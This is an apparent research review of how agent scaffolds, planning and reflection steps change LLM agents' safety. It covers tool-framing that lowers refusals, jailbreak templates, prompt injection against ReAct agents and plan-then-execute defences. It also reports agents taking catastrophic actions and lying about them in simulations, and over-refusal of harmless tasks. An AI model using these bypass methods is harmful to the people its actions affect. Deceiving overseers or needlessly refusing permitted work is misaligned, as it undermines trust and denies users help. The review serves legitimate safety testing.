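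Lasso built an agent that tries to make simulated business applications reveal confidential information or produce harmful content. It varied the agent's scaffold but kept the targets the same. Five models each made 100 attempts under deepagents, an open-source scaffold, and 100 under Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent carries out an attack it has been given, and doesn't show which scaffold would make an ordinary agent harder to attack.

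As with the parsing failures under OpenCode, Kimi's low rate under the Claude SDK reflects an agent that had mostly stopped working. It averaged one turn per attack and won once, compared with 14.3 turns and 22 wins under deepagents (slightly fewer wins than Underhill's percentage implies). The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso had to put a translation layer between it and other companies' models, and Sromin says the attack "quietly dies" there. Claude Sonnet 5, which needed no translation, scored nearly the same under both scaffolds.

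Microsoft Azure's content filter, which is outside the model, also affected the results. It blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks under deepagents and none under the Claude SDK on the same missions, because the two scaffolds format their requests differently. Testers should log such blocks separately from refusals so that the model doesn't get credit for them.

Neither scaffold offers a baseline without planning. According to TechTalks, deepagents adds 7,041 characters of its own after the user's instructions, including guidance on planning tasks. The Claude SDK supplies a planning tool whose description alone is 9,114 characters long. Both sent this material to the model even though Lasso told the attacker to use a single messaging tool. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the planning material.

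### What tools change before any planning

A chat model's safety can change as soon as it has tools, even without a planning or review step. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this with harmful tasks from *AgentHarm*. Models refused less often when they were shown the relevant tools than in ordinary conversation, and less often still when the request called for a tool action. Their internal representations also began to shift when the tools appeared, before any explicit instruction to call one.

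The wording of a request has an effect of its own. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses 1,040 matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same harmful purpose, but one states the request directly and the other expresses it as tool operations. The tool version lowered refusals by 10.9 to 40.2 percentage points when the prompt also cast the model as an agent:

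| Model | Direct request refused | Tool version refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

The effect was strong for fraud and discrimination, where the models complied with more than half of the tool versions. They still refused most requests for hate speech. The tool version may work by dividing a harmful goal into operations that each look legitimate, which would help less with hate speech because the harm is in the words themselves. The experiment measured only whether the models refused, not whether they completed the harmful task.

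In *Before Retrieval Begins*, the models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful tool calls. The operation named in the request changed how often the models made a call by 19 percentage points, and it also had an effect when the researchers replaced the operation with a neutral one.

Gupta and colleagues looked inside five models for a cause of the gap between refusing in chat and refusing to act. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal and strengthened it. This nearly eliminated unsafe tool calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. They conclude that the pattern explains only part of the gap.

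### An early attempt to take a web agent apart

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which parts of a scaffold were responsible for the difference between a chat model and an agent. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and OpenHands, a scaffold that can operate a web browser. They gave each configuration ten harmful requests, three times each.

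On its own, GPT-4o refused the malicious commands all 30 times. The complete web agent never objected in 14 of 30 runs (46.6%) and completed the harmful task in ten (33.3%). The paper's headline figure is the 46.6%, which it presents as the rate at which the agent follows malicious commands.

Chiang and colleagues added the scaffold's components to the bare model step by step to find the cause, then changed two features of the complete agent.

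| Configuration | Refused outright |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% |
| User's goal also placed in the standing instructions | 93.3% |
| The same, with the whole action sequence planned first | 83.3% |
| The same, with actions chosen one at a time instead | 73.3% |
| Complete agent, with web observations and a history of actions | 53.3% |
| Complete agent without paraphrasing of the user's goal | 66.7% |
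| Complete agent on real instead of mock websites | 10.0% |

Comparing the two configurations that generate actions differently comes closest to testing planning here. Chiang and colleagues had predicted that an agent choosing one action at a time might miss the harmful purpose of the whole task, while a complete plan would make it visible. The result fits this prediction, but the difference is only three runs out of 30. Treating the runs as independent gives a rough 95% interval from 11 points in favor of choosing actions one at a time to 31 points in favor of planning first. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat the same ten requests. Neither configuration could operate the browser, so the comparison concerns only what GPT-4o was willing to write.

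The components also interact. When the user's goal appeared only in the user's message, neither way of generating actions reduced refusals. Action generation reduced refusals only when Chiang and colleagues also copied the goal into the standing instructions. If they had tested action generation only on the bare model, they would have concluded that it made no difference.

In the last two rows, refusals and completed harm did not change together. Removing the paraphrasing step raised outright refusals by 13.3 points without reducing completed harm. On real websites, the agent refused outright in only 10% of runs but completed the harmful task in just 3.3%, because it had trouble operating the more complicated pages. With better browser skills, the agent could complete more harmful tasks even if it were no more willing to cause harm.

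This experiment used one older model and ten requests, so it can't establish how much each component matters in current agents. But unlike the larger studies of complete scaffolds, it separates planning everything first from choosing one action at a time.

### Why "agents are less safe" does not imply "deeper scaffolds are less safe"

The difference in safety between a chat model and an agent includes the effect of giving the model tools, so we can't infer from these results that a planning agent is less safe than one that runs a plain loop. Planning adds more scaffolding, but it could make the agent safer.

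Writing H for the harm rate, the full difference has two parts:

H(planning agent) − H(chat model) = [H(plain loop) − H(chat model)] + [H(planning agent) − H(plain loop)]

Suppose that in the version of the customer-records task where the manager wants records destroyed before an audit, the chat model agrees to help in 5 of 100 runs, the plain loop deletes the records in 40, and the planning agent deletes them in 25. The planning agent's harm rate is 20 points higher than the chat model's, because the plain loop and its tools add 35 points and planning removes 15. Someone who tested only the chat model and the planning agent might remove the planning step to make the agent safer, which would raise the harm rate from 25% to 40%.

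The evidence on tools suggests that the difference between the bare model and the agent can be large even without an added planning or review step. Models refused less once they had tools or saw a request worded as tool operations. Apart from the small comparison by Chiang and colleagues, none of the experiments on complete scaffolds isolates the effect of the planning and review steps.

The results for complete scaffolds are also mixed. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, CACTUS lowered GPT-5.2's harm rate under the adaptive attack from 56% to 36%, while explicit refusals rose from 10% to 40%. These results don't show whether more planning raises the harm rate, because the researchers did not vary the number of planning or review steps.

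The inference would be more reasonable if planning and review worsened whatever makes agents less safe. Context length is a plausible cause. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes harmful requests harder to filter, and their agent refused less often once it had web observations and a history of its actions. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) similarly suggests that, in models that work with images as well as text, the harmful purpose of the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and the model concentrates on reporting what the tools found. A long plan or review could have the same effect.

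But the same research found that the models regained some of their tendency to refuse when the scaffold repeated the original request and image just before the final response. This step made the agent safer even though it lengthened the context, so context length alone doesn't determine safety. A plan that restates the user's purpose might help in a similar way, while one that lists only technical operations might lower refusals, as the tool wording did.

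A tester can separate these possibilities by running four arms: the plain loop, the loop with neutral text of equal length, the loop with a plan that must state the purpose of the task, and the loop with a plan that lists only operations. If the harm rate rises equally in all three arms with added text, the extra length is the likely cause. If it rises only with the list of operations, the content of the plan matters more than the number of steps.

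## Testing what a planning step does

A planning step can change how often an agent refuses a harmful task, and it can also change how much of the task the agent completes when it goes ahead. If r is the share of harmful tasks that the agent refuses before doing any damage, and c is the share of the rest that it completes, the harm rate is:

H = (1 − r) × c

Suppose an agent in a plain loop refuses 40% of harmful tasks and completes 60% of the rest, for a harm rate of 36%. With a planning step, it refuses 50%, but it also becomes more capable and completes 80% of the rest, for a harm rate of 40%. A tester who counted only refusals would report that safety improved by 10 percentage points, even though planning raised the harm rate by 4 points.

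### How a plan can prevent harm or help it along

Planning may lead to more refusals because the model has to consider the whole task before its first action. When the office manager wants customer records destroyed before an audit, each search and deletion looks ordinary on its own. If the model has to explain the purpose of the deletions in its plan, it will probably mention the audit. Planning can also protect against prompt injection. If the scaffold fixes the plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, a planted instruction can't add a new action.

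A planning step can limit prompt injection, keep the agent following a bad plan, and make it better at finishing harmful tasks. The overall harm rate measures only the combined effect. To separate these effects, a tester can log whether the agent refused while planning, whether the plan contained a harmful action, whether the agent carried out that action, and whether it departed from the plan.

### AgentHarm's comparison of prompts

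*AgentHarm* includes an early test of planning instructions. The benchmark has 110 base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories of harm, from fraud to terrorism. Each base task comes in a detailed and an open-ended version, and each version comes with and without a hint about which tool to call first, which makes 440 tasks. Each task requires two to eight different tools, which return prepared answers and have no effect outside the test.

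In one experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a sentence or two to the agent's standing instructions and left the loop unchanged. In the step-by-step prompt, they told the model to "think step-by-step before generating each response". In the ReAct prompt, they told it to reason before acting, and to describe which function calls it would use and how those calls fitted into its plan. In the refusal prompt, they told it to refuse malicious or illegal activity and to prioritize that instruction over others.

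They tested three models from 2024, with direct requests and with a jailbreak template, which is fixed text placed around the request and meant to prevent a refusal. Each cell gives the harm score, then the refusal rate.

| Model and request | Default | Step by step | ReAct | Refusal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 48.4% / 48.9% | 49.2% / 47.7% | 32.8% / 61.7% | 16.6% / 82.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 13.5% / 85.2% | 11.7% / 87.1% | 6.6% / 93.2% | 4.6% / 95.1% |
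| Mistral Large 2, direct | 82.2% / 1.1% | 81.4% / 3.8% | 72.3% / 10.6% | 69.1% / 32.7% |
| GPT-4o, jailbreak | 72.7% / 13.6% | 72.7% / 12.9% | 72.6% / 13.3% | 9.5% / 89.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, jailbreak | 68.7% / 16.7% | 60.0% / 27.3% | 73.1% / 13.3% | 29.4% / 67.0% |
| Mistral Large 2, jailbreak | 80.5% / 0% | 81.6% / 0% | 80.8% / 0% | 79.5% / 0% |

On direct requests, telling the model to think step by step changed the harm score by less than 2 points in every model, while the ReAct prompt lowered it by 7 to 16 points. Both prompts ask the model to write more before it acts, but only the ReAct prompt makes it name the tools it intends to use and relate them to a plan. This suggests that the content of the text matters more than its presence, but the experiment could not confirm this because it had no arm in which the model wrote filler text before acting.

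Under the ReAct prompt, harm fell about as much as refusals rose (by 15.6 and 12.8 points for GPT-4o, and by 9.9 and 9.5 points for Mistral Large 2). The prompt therefore seems to have worked mainly by making the models refuse more often. The benchmark could hardly have shown the opposite risk, that planning makes an agent better at causing harm, because its tasks are fairly easy and GPT-4o already scored 90.1% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse.

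Under the jailbreak, the ReAct prompt no longer helped. Adding it left GPT-4o's harm score unchanged and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 4.4 points. Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned the jailbreak template without these prompts, and they suggest that further work might produce a template that works better against them. A tester who tried only direct requests would have missed that a fixed, widely known kind of attack removes the prompt's protection.

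The refusal prompt, which asks for no planning, did better than the ReAct prompt in every case, although it barely helped Mistral Large 2 under the jailbreak. A planning step therefore has to do better than a refusal prompt to justify its extra computation.

These numbers come from the public test set of 264 tasks. If the tasks are independent, a rough 95% interval for GPT-4o's rise in refusals under the ReAct prompt is 4 to 21 points. But the set includes several versions of the same base task, and the model probably responds to them similarly, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 264 separate tasks. The experiment tested prompt wording within a plain loop, with no separate planning call.

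Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this prompt comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is best treated as evidence about older models. The closest result for a newer model is in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), where a scaffold with explicit safety reasoning and a refusal action raised the refusal rates of GPT-4o and GPT-5 from zero to more than 90%. The scaffold added both components at once, so the increase can't be attributed to either one alone.

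### Keeping to a tool once the model has named it

Describing tool calls in advance may have a drawback, because a model that has named a tool tends to go on to use it. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) studied this with prompt injections that each called for a single harmful action. The researchers compared the ordinary attack with a condition in which they wrote the intention to carry out the harmful action into the agent's first thought.

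This is better evidence than a correlation between thoughts and actions in ordinary runs, because the experimenters supplied the thought. In an ordinary run, the model may name a tool because it is already going to use it, so the thought may not have caused the action.

The table gives attack success rates. The last two columns show how reflection affected the ordinary attack. Reflection was either an added instruction to the agent or a separate reviewer that judged whether it was safe to continue.

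| Model | Ordinary attack | Intention written into first thought | Agent told to reflect | Separate reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 30.3% | 98.3% | 27.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 77.6% | 62.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.5% | 79.7% | 48.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.3% | 95.4% | 11.6% | 0% |

GPT-4o mini resisted the ordinary attack well but nearly always carried out the action once the thought was in place. Nakash and colleagues conclude that ReAct agents judge safety mainly while writing the thought and seldom reconsider afterwards. In some successful attacks, the agent wrote down its doubts but still carried out the action.

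For Llama 3.1, the supplied thought added only 7 points, so the strength of this commitment varies widely between models. The experiment did not measure how often an agent would write such a thought on its own. All four models are from 2024 or earlier, and another model simulated the tool results.

The separate reviewer cut attack success to under 9%, but it flagged 16% of 1,000 harmless thoughts. If it reviewed six thoughts per run and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 65% of harmless runs. A narrower reviewer, which flagged thoughts only when the agent already sounded reluctant, raised no false alarms but left attack success between 8.6% and 60.2%.

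To test a planning agent's commitment to a plan, a tester can run it on the same task with a finished plan that includes one harmful step, and with no plan supplied. If the agent causes harm much more often with the supplied plan, it is following the plan without judging the steps. The tester can also put a warning in a tool result halfway through the task, such as "legal hold" beside some of the customer records, to see whether the agent can still depart from the plan.

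### When the harm is spread over several steps

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates two things that could make a harmful task harder to recognise: complexity, set by the number of tool calls, and concealment, set by how well the request hides its purpose. Its benchmark, OASIS, has three levels of each, with about 40 harmful tasks at each of the nine combinations (375 in total), plus 60 harmless tasks. The agents use 53 general-purpose tools with simulated results.

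Each agent did the tasks both when it could choose its own tools and when it was given the correct tool for each step. In the second setup, it only had to fill in the arguments, so it had almost no planning to do.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, own choice of tools | Harmful tasks refused, tools supplied | Harmless tasks refused, own choice | Harmless tasks refused, tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
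| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 8.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 76.0% | 95.2% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 73.1% | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 63.2% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% | 8.3% |

Every model refused more of the harmful tasks when it was given the correct sequence of tools instead of having to choose them. Ma and colleagues think this is because the burden of planning crowds out the model's judgement of safety. But the supplied sequence is itself a plan, and the models may have refused more because it revealed what the task would lead to. In that case the result would support planning, because it would show that a model judges safety better when it can see the steps. The experiment can't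 separate these explanations, because supplying the tools both reduced the work and added information. A third arm, in which the agent lists the tools itself before acting, would help.

Some of GPT-5 Mini's gain is over-caution, since it refused 21 of 60 harmless tasks, up from 6. The two Qwen3-235B models improved with no change in how many harmless tasks they refused.

Concealment lowered refusals fairly steadily, but complexity had no consistent effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents seem safer on long tasks because they fail to plan them and the failure looks like a refusal. They also note in their introduction that a longer sequence may reveal more of the user's intent, which could explain the result too. Scoring inability and refusal separately would distinguish between these explanations.

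When the researchers asked the models beforehand whether a harmful task involved potential harm, the models said yes more than 99% of the time. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 39% of those tasks when it chose its own tools. This suggests that the main problem isn't a lack of knowledge, at least when the models are asked about harm. A planning prompt that includes the question might help them act on that knowledge. However, the 99% covers only the harmful tasks, and "potential harm" is a low bar. Without the same figure for harmless tasks, we can't tell whether the models were recognising danger or would have said yes to any task.

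OASIS also recorded when the agents refused. 75% of GPT-5's refusals came after it had begun to act, compared with only 4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 still carried out only 13.7% of the harmful steps on average, compared with 55.7% for Gemini. A test that checks only the plan for refusals would miss most of GPT-5's. The results warrant some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks, which human experts then checked, and the preprint's reference list still has placeholder entries.

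The effect of a plan is easier to see when one model plans and another acts. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026), a planner model receives the request and an executor model carries out the planner's steps. When a Claude planner refused a harmful request, a GPT executor complied in 6.3% of cases. When the planner wrote steps, the executor complied in 78.6% of cases, compared with 64.4% when the experimenters reworded requests in operational language and sent them straight to the executor. In one case, the planner's steps were to connect to a database and delete a table.

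The paper concludes that the planner makes the agent safer by refusing requests, and that breaking the task into steps does not help. If the planner refuses a share r of requests, overall compliance is 6.3% × r + 78.6% × (1 − r), so the break-even point is an r of about 20%, above which compliance falls below 64.4%. This assumes that the requests the planner refuses are otherwise like those it passes on, which is probably not true. The planner presumably refused the most blatant requests and passed on those that the executor would have been more willing to accept anyway, so the 78.6% may overstate the danger of the steps themselves.

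*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 570 long tasks with simulated tools, covering nine kinds of risk. In one, the user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking subtasks, and the agent passes only if it refuses or stops before any harmful action. In others, the user means well, but the agent might, for example, complete an ambiguous request based on a false assumption or carry out subtasks in an order that causes damage. In these cases, the agent passes if it completes the task with suitable precautions or pauses to ask.

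The table gives the share of safe runs for seven of the models.

| Model | Harmful goal split up | Ambiguous request | Order of subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.5% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.8% | 2.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.9% | 26.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.2% | 16.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 14.7% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5% | 1.5% | 30.9% |

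The best models of 2025 had become good at noticing a harmful goal split into pieces, but they were still poor at noticing when they did not know what the user meant. The customer-records task depends on the second ability. If the manager has forgotten the retention policy, an agent that checks its plan for malice will find none. A planning prompt for such tasks should have the agent identify what it has assumed without checking.

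GPT-5's low score on split-up goals seems to conflict with its 78% refusal rate in OASIS. The scoring may explain part of this, because an agent that often stops midway can still fail a test that allows no harmful action.

LPS-Bench ran all its agents in one framework, so it measures how often long plans go wrong but not whether a planning step makes them better or worse. Adding safety advice to the prompt helped some models, mostly the stronger ones, but left many failures. In a small extension, Chen and colleagues bundled tool operations into reusable skills so that the agent planned in larger units. GPT-5.1 then handled 70% of ambiguous requests safely instead of 10%, but on requests that it should not have taken literally, its safe rate fell from 70% to 10%. These results are tentative because each condition had only ten cases. On the original version of the ten prompt-injection cases,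 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 20% of runs, compared with 94% in the main experiment, so the small sample doesn't represent the whole benchmark well.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted

The order in which an agent plans and reads outside data affects its resistance to prompt injection more than the quality of its plan does. In a plan-then-execute design, the planner receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes the full list of tool calls, with blanks for values it doesn't have yet. The scaffold stores the list, runs the calls in order, and fills the blanks from earlier results. It rejects any call the model proposes that isn't on the list.

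In the customer-records task, the stored plan might be to search for inactive customers, read the retention policy, remove the protected records from the list and delete the rest. If an attacker has left an instruction in a notes field telling the agent to email the database to an outside address, the agent will read it during the search but won't send the email, because the plan has no email call. The program provides this protection whether or not the model recognises the attack.

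The attacker can still influence how the blanks are filled. If the attacker claims in the notes field that a protected customer closed the account and waived all record-keeping, the model may add that customer to the deletion list, and the plan already includes the deletion call. If the user had asked the agent to email a report to whichever address the file gives, the attacker could change the address. A fair test of this design therefore needs attacks on the arguments of permitted calls as well as attacks that try to add a call. If it includes only attacks that try to add a call, the attack success rate will be close to zero because the design blocks calls that aren't in the plan.

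A fixed plan also prevents the agent from acting on useful information it didn't expect. If a search result shows that some records are under legal hold, an agent that can't change its plan can't look up what that means. The scaffold could let it plan again, but the agent would then be planning after it had read untrusted text, which would give an attacker another chance to influence the plan. Writing branches in advance, such as "if a record has a hold, skip it", partly solves this, but only for situations the planner can foresee.

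*ActGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence that audits actions before they run, scored how well planning worked over different horizons with three models. Without an attack, complete plans scored between 10 and 16, while plans made one step at a time scored between 59 and 72. Under attack, complete plans scored 0 and stepwise plans 54 to 70. These scores give some idea of how much worse a complete plan can work, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops. *ActGuard* also notes that in *AgentDyn*, a benchmark where agents have to adapt to what they find, restricting the tools too early can block operations that the task needs later.

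The scaffold can fix more of the plan in advance when the user gives fuller instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) grouped tasks by how much the user left to the agent. In its banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the user gave full instructions, 23.2% in the middle group, and 66.7% when the agent had the most freedom. The groups are small, but the order was broadly the same in the other sets of tasks. A plan-then-execute design is easiest to apply to fully specified tasks, where there is least to gain. For an open request such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", the agent has to read the material before it can know what to do.

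The protection also depends on keeping untrusted text away from the planner. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), injections aimed at the planning phase succeeded in 50.7% of GPT-5.5's undefended runs on tasks from *AgentDojo*. If a planner reads old notes, shared documents or a stranger's tool description, an attacker may get a harmful step into the plan, and the scaffold will then enforce it. *PEAR* (2025) has a useful design for testing this. It varies the planner and executor models separately, and places injections at the start of the planner's work and at the start and end of the executor's.

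Testers should use attacks that adapt to the defence and also measure how many harmless tasks the agent completes. *AutoDojo* reports results for PIGuard, a filter rather than a planning step, that show why both matter. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the filter reduced the success of a fixed attack to zero, but attacks generated for the test still succeeded 8.2% of the time, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A plan-then-execute design could also fail to stop adaptive attacks and cause the agent to complete fewer harmless tasks.

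### Reasoning inside the model

The same mechanisms could apply when a reasoning model plans by itself in a plain loop. Many studies examine this by comparing reasoning models with other models, with mixed results.

In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models. In a third of them, an agent in charge of a war or a biology laboratory chose from a short list of actions, one of them catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. To make the simulation stressful, the researchers gave each action a 75% chance of going badly and had a supervisor always refuse permission for the catastrophic one. The remaining simulations tested whether an agent that had taken the catastrophic action would lie about it.

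The abstract concludes that stronger reasoning often increases the risk. In the main experiment, the four models that write long chains of reasoning, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, did take the catastrophic action unusually often. But among the other eight models, those with better reasoning scores tended to be safer. The study shows that particular models behaved badly under pressure, but it can't show that their reasoning was the cause, because every agent had to write out its reasoning before each action and there was no condition without reasoning for comparison.

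In the same study, changing the agent's authority had a clear effect. When the instructions required GPT-4o to get permission first, it took the catastrophic action in at most ten of 1,000 simulations per scenario.

The early reasoning models looked safer on openly malicious requests. The *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard, hosted at Princeton, lists later runs of the same test, in which OpenAI's o1 refused 75.6% of harmful tasks and GPT-4o refused 47.2%. Their harm scores were 13.9% and 46.6%. They scored similarly on harmless tasks, at 78.0% and 82.7%, so o1 wasn't safer merely because it was less able. OASIS found the opposite for Qwen3-235B, whose thinking version refused 27.2% of harmful tasks, while the ordinary version refused 74.4%. In both comparisons, the two models differ in their training as well as in their reasoning. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning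 weakened the Qwen model's safety training.

Comparing a single model at different levels of reasoning effort avoids much of this problem. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful aim through a long text, so the model had to combine them to recognise the harm. As effort increased from low to high, the share of safe responses rose from 7% to 60% and then 76%. Failures to recognise the assembled aim as harmful fell from 72.7% to 21.7% and then 13.0%. This is the most direct evidence that extra reasoning can help a model recognise a harmful purpose. The test covered written responses, not tool calls, and the paper warns that more effort may also change the style of the response or activate the model's safety policy in some other way.

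*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that open models made more of the unsafe tool calls requested by injected instructions when they reasoned for longer. The experimenters had told the models that they could call tools while reasoning, which may explain some of the effect. If each stretch of reasoning independently has a 5% chance of producing an unsafe call, ten stretches have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, even if the model's judgement stays the same. An agent that can call tools only after it finishes reasoning wouldn't face that particular risk.

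Together, these two results support only a hypothesis that reasoning helps against misuse and hurts against injection, because the experiments used different models, tasks and measures. Qwen's result in OASIS is evidence against the part about misuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) described it as still unclear whether longer thinking lets a model weigh a harmful request or whether attacks steer the thinking early on.

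A test of a planning step can have four conditions: low and high reasoning effort, each with and without the step. In a hypothetical result, planning cuts the harm rate from 30% to 20% at low effort and from 18% to 17% at high effort. The step would then be worth adding to an agent running at low effort, but at high effort it would mostly repeat reasoning the model already does. The tester should run the four conditions separately for misuse, prompt injection and unintended harm, since a planning step that helps an agent notice the hidden purpose of a user's request may not stop it from following instructions injected by a third party.

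## Testing what a reflection step does

A reviewer can use information that nobody had when the agent wrote its plan. By the time the agent proposes to delete the 1,200 customer records, it has seen the search results, and the reviewer can check the exact call. The review prevents harm only if the reviewer objects and the objection changes what happens next. If an agent without review causes harm in a share H₀ of runs, the reviewer objects in a share d of those runs, and a share s of the objections prevents the harm, the harm rate with review is:

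H₁ = H₀ × (1 − d × s)

Suppose an agent would delete protected records in 40% of runs without review, and a reviewer objects in 80% of those runs. If every objection stops the deletion, the harm rate falls to 8%. If the agent goes ahead after half of the objections, the rate falls only to 24%. A tester who records only the final harm rate can't distinguish a reviewer that misses harm from one that the agent ignores. This calculation also leaves out any harm that the review adds, for example when an agent reflects on a blocked deletion and decides to remove the legal hold.

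### Four designs called reflection

| Design | What the reviewer sees | When it runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction to think again | The agent's whole context, including its own reasoning | Within the agent's own output, usually before an action | Revise the action or refuse in text |
| Explicit safety question | The same context, plus a list of risks or conditions to consider | Before an action, or once after the whole plan | Revise, refuse or stop the run |
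| Review in a separate call, often by another model | Only what the scaffold passes on | Before each tool call, or after the run | Block a call, or send back feedback for another attempt |
| Training on reflective examples | Whatever the trained agent sees | When the trained model writes a review, which may be never | Whatever the training rewarded |

A refusal depends on the agent's decision, while the program enforces a block even if the agent would have continued. In the formula, a block brings s close to 1, although the agent may still find another way to cause the same harm.

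The evidence is weakest for a general instruction to think again. In *AgentHarm*, telling a model to think step by step barely changed the harm scores. In tests by Nakash and colleagues, telling agents to reflect protected them far less against prompt injection than using a separate reviewer did.

### Telling an agent when to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, compared a vague instruction with an explicit one. They tested 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. The users meant no harm but left out important information. For example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and an agent that doesn't ask for more information may let in the wrong person.

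The baseline was a ReAct agent with no stated option to quit. In one variant, the instructions allowed the agent to quit at any time. In the other, they required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, needed more information about the task or the situation, or didn't know enough to judge its actions. Qwen3-32B, itself one of the tested models, rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table gives results for five of the 12 models.

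| Model | Safety: baseline | Safety: option to quit | Safety: explicit conditions | Helpfulness: baseline | Helpfulness: explicit conditions | Tasks quit under explicit conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 1.47 | 2.23 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.28 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 57.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 19.3% |
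| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.7% |

Across all 12 models, the explicit conditions raised safety by an average of 0.39, and the bare option to quit by 0.17. The explicit conditions worked mainly for the proprietary models, which gained 0.64 on average. Llama 3.1 8B almost never quit and became no safer.

Average helpfulness reportedly fell by only 0.03, but that score doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72.4% of its tasks. If quit tasks earned no helpfulness points, its average could have been at most 0.83, yet it was 1.05. The scoring must therefore have given credit for at least some of the tasks it quit. That may be reasonable when stopping to ask is the best response, but it means the score can't replace a measure of how many harmless tasks the agent completes. The benchmark also favors quitting, because its tasks are designed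 to contain a missing detail and a risk. Testers should run the same prompt on fully specified harmless tasks, where an agent has no good reason to stop.

The prompt adds no review step, so the study shows how much an explicit safety instruction can do in a plain loop. Any reflection step with similar wording should have to improve on that result.

### MOSAIC and the missing refusal option

MOSAIC, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, makes the safety check a distinct part of the agent's output. On each turn, the model writes a plan and then decides whether to write a safety check, which covers potential harm, irreversible effects, changes in permissions and risks in the latest tool results. It ends the turn by calling a tool, giving a final answer or calling a refusal tool, which stops the run. The same model performs all these steps with the full context available.

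The researchers added this scaffold to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training them, and used it to train three open models. The table gives results on *AgentHarm* before and after. The last column combines the reported refusal rates and scores, counting each refused harmless task as zero.

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Score on all harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
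| GPT-4o | 31% → 7% | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | 80% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 11% → 6% | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | 68% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18% → 9% | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 44% → 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9% → 8% | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 57% → 54% |
| Phi-4 | 6% → 9% | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 44% → 61% |

In the paper's most striking result, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. But the baseline had neither the safety check nor the refusal tool, and no condition added the refusal tool alone. The prompt that introduces this tool also requires the model to call it if a task is unsafe. A similar instruction in *AgentHarm*, without any review step, cut GPT-4o's harm score by about two thirds, compared with about three quarters here. The two experiments used different prompts and judges, so this comparison is rough, but the instruction to refuse could account for most of the improvement.

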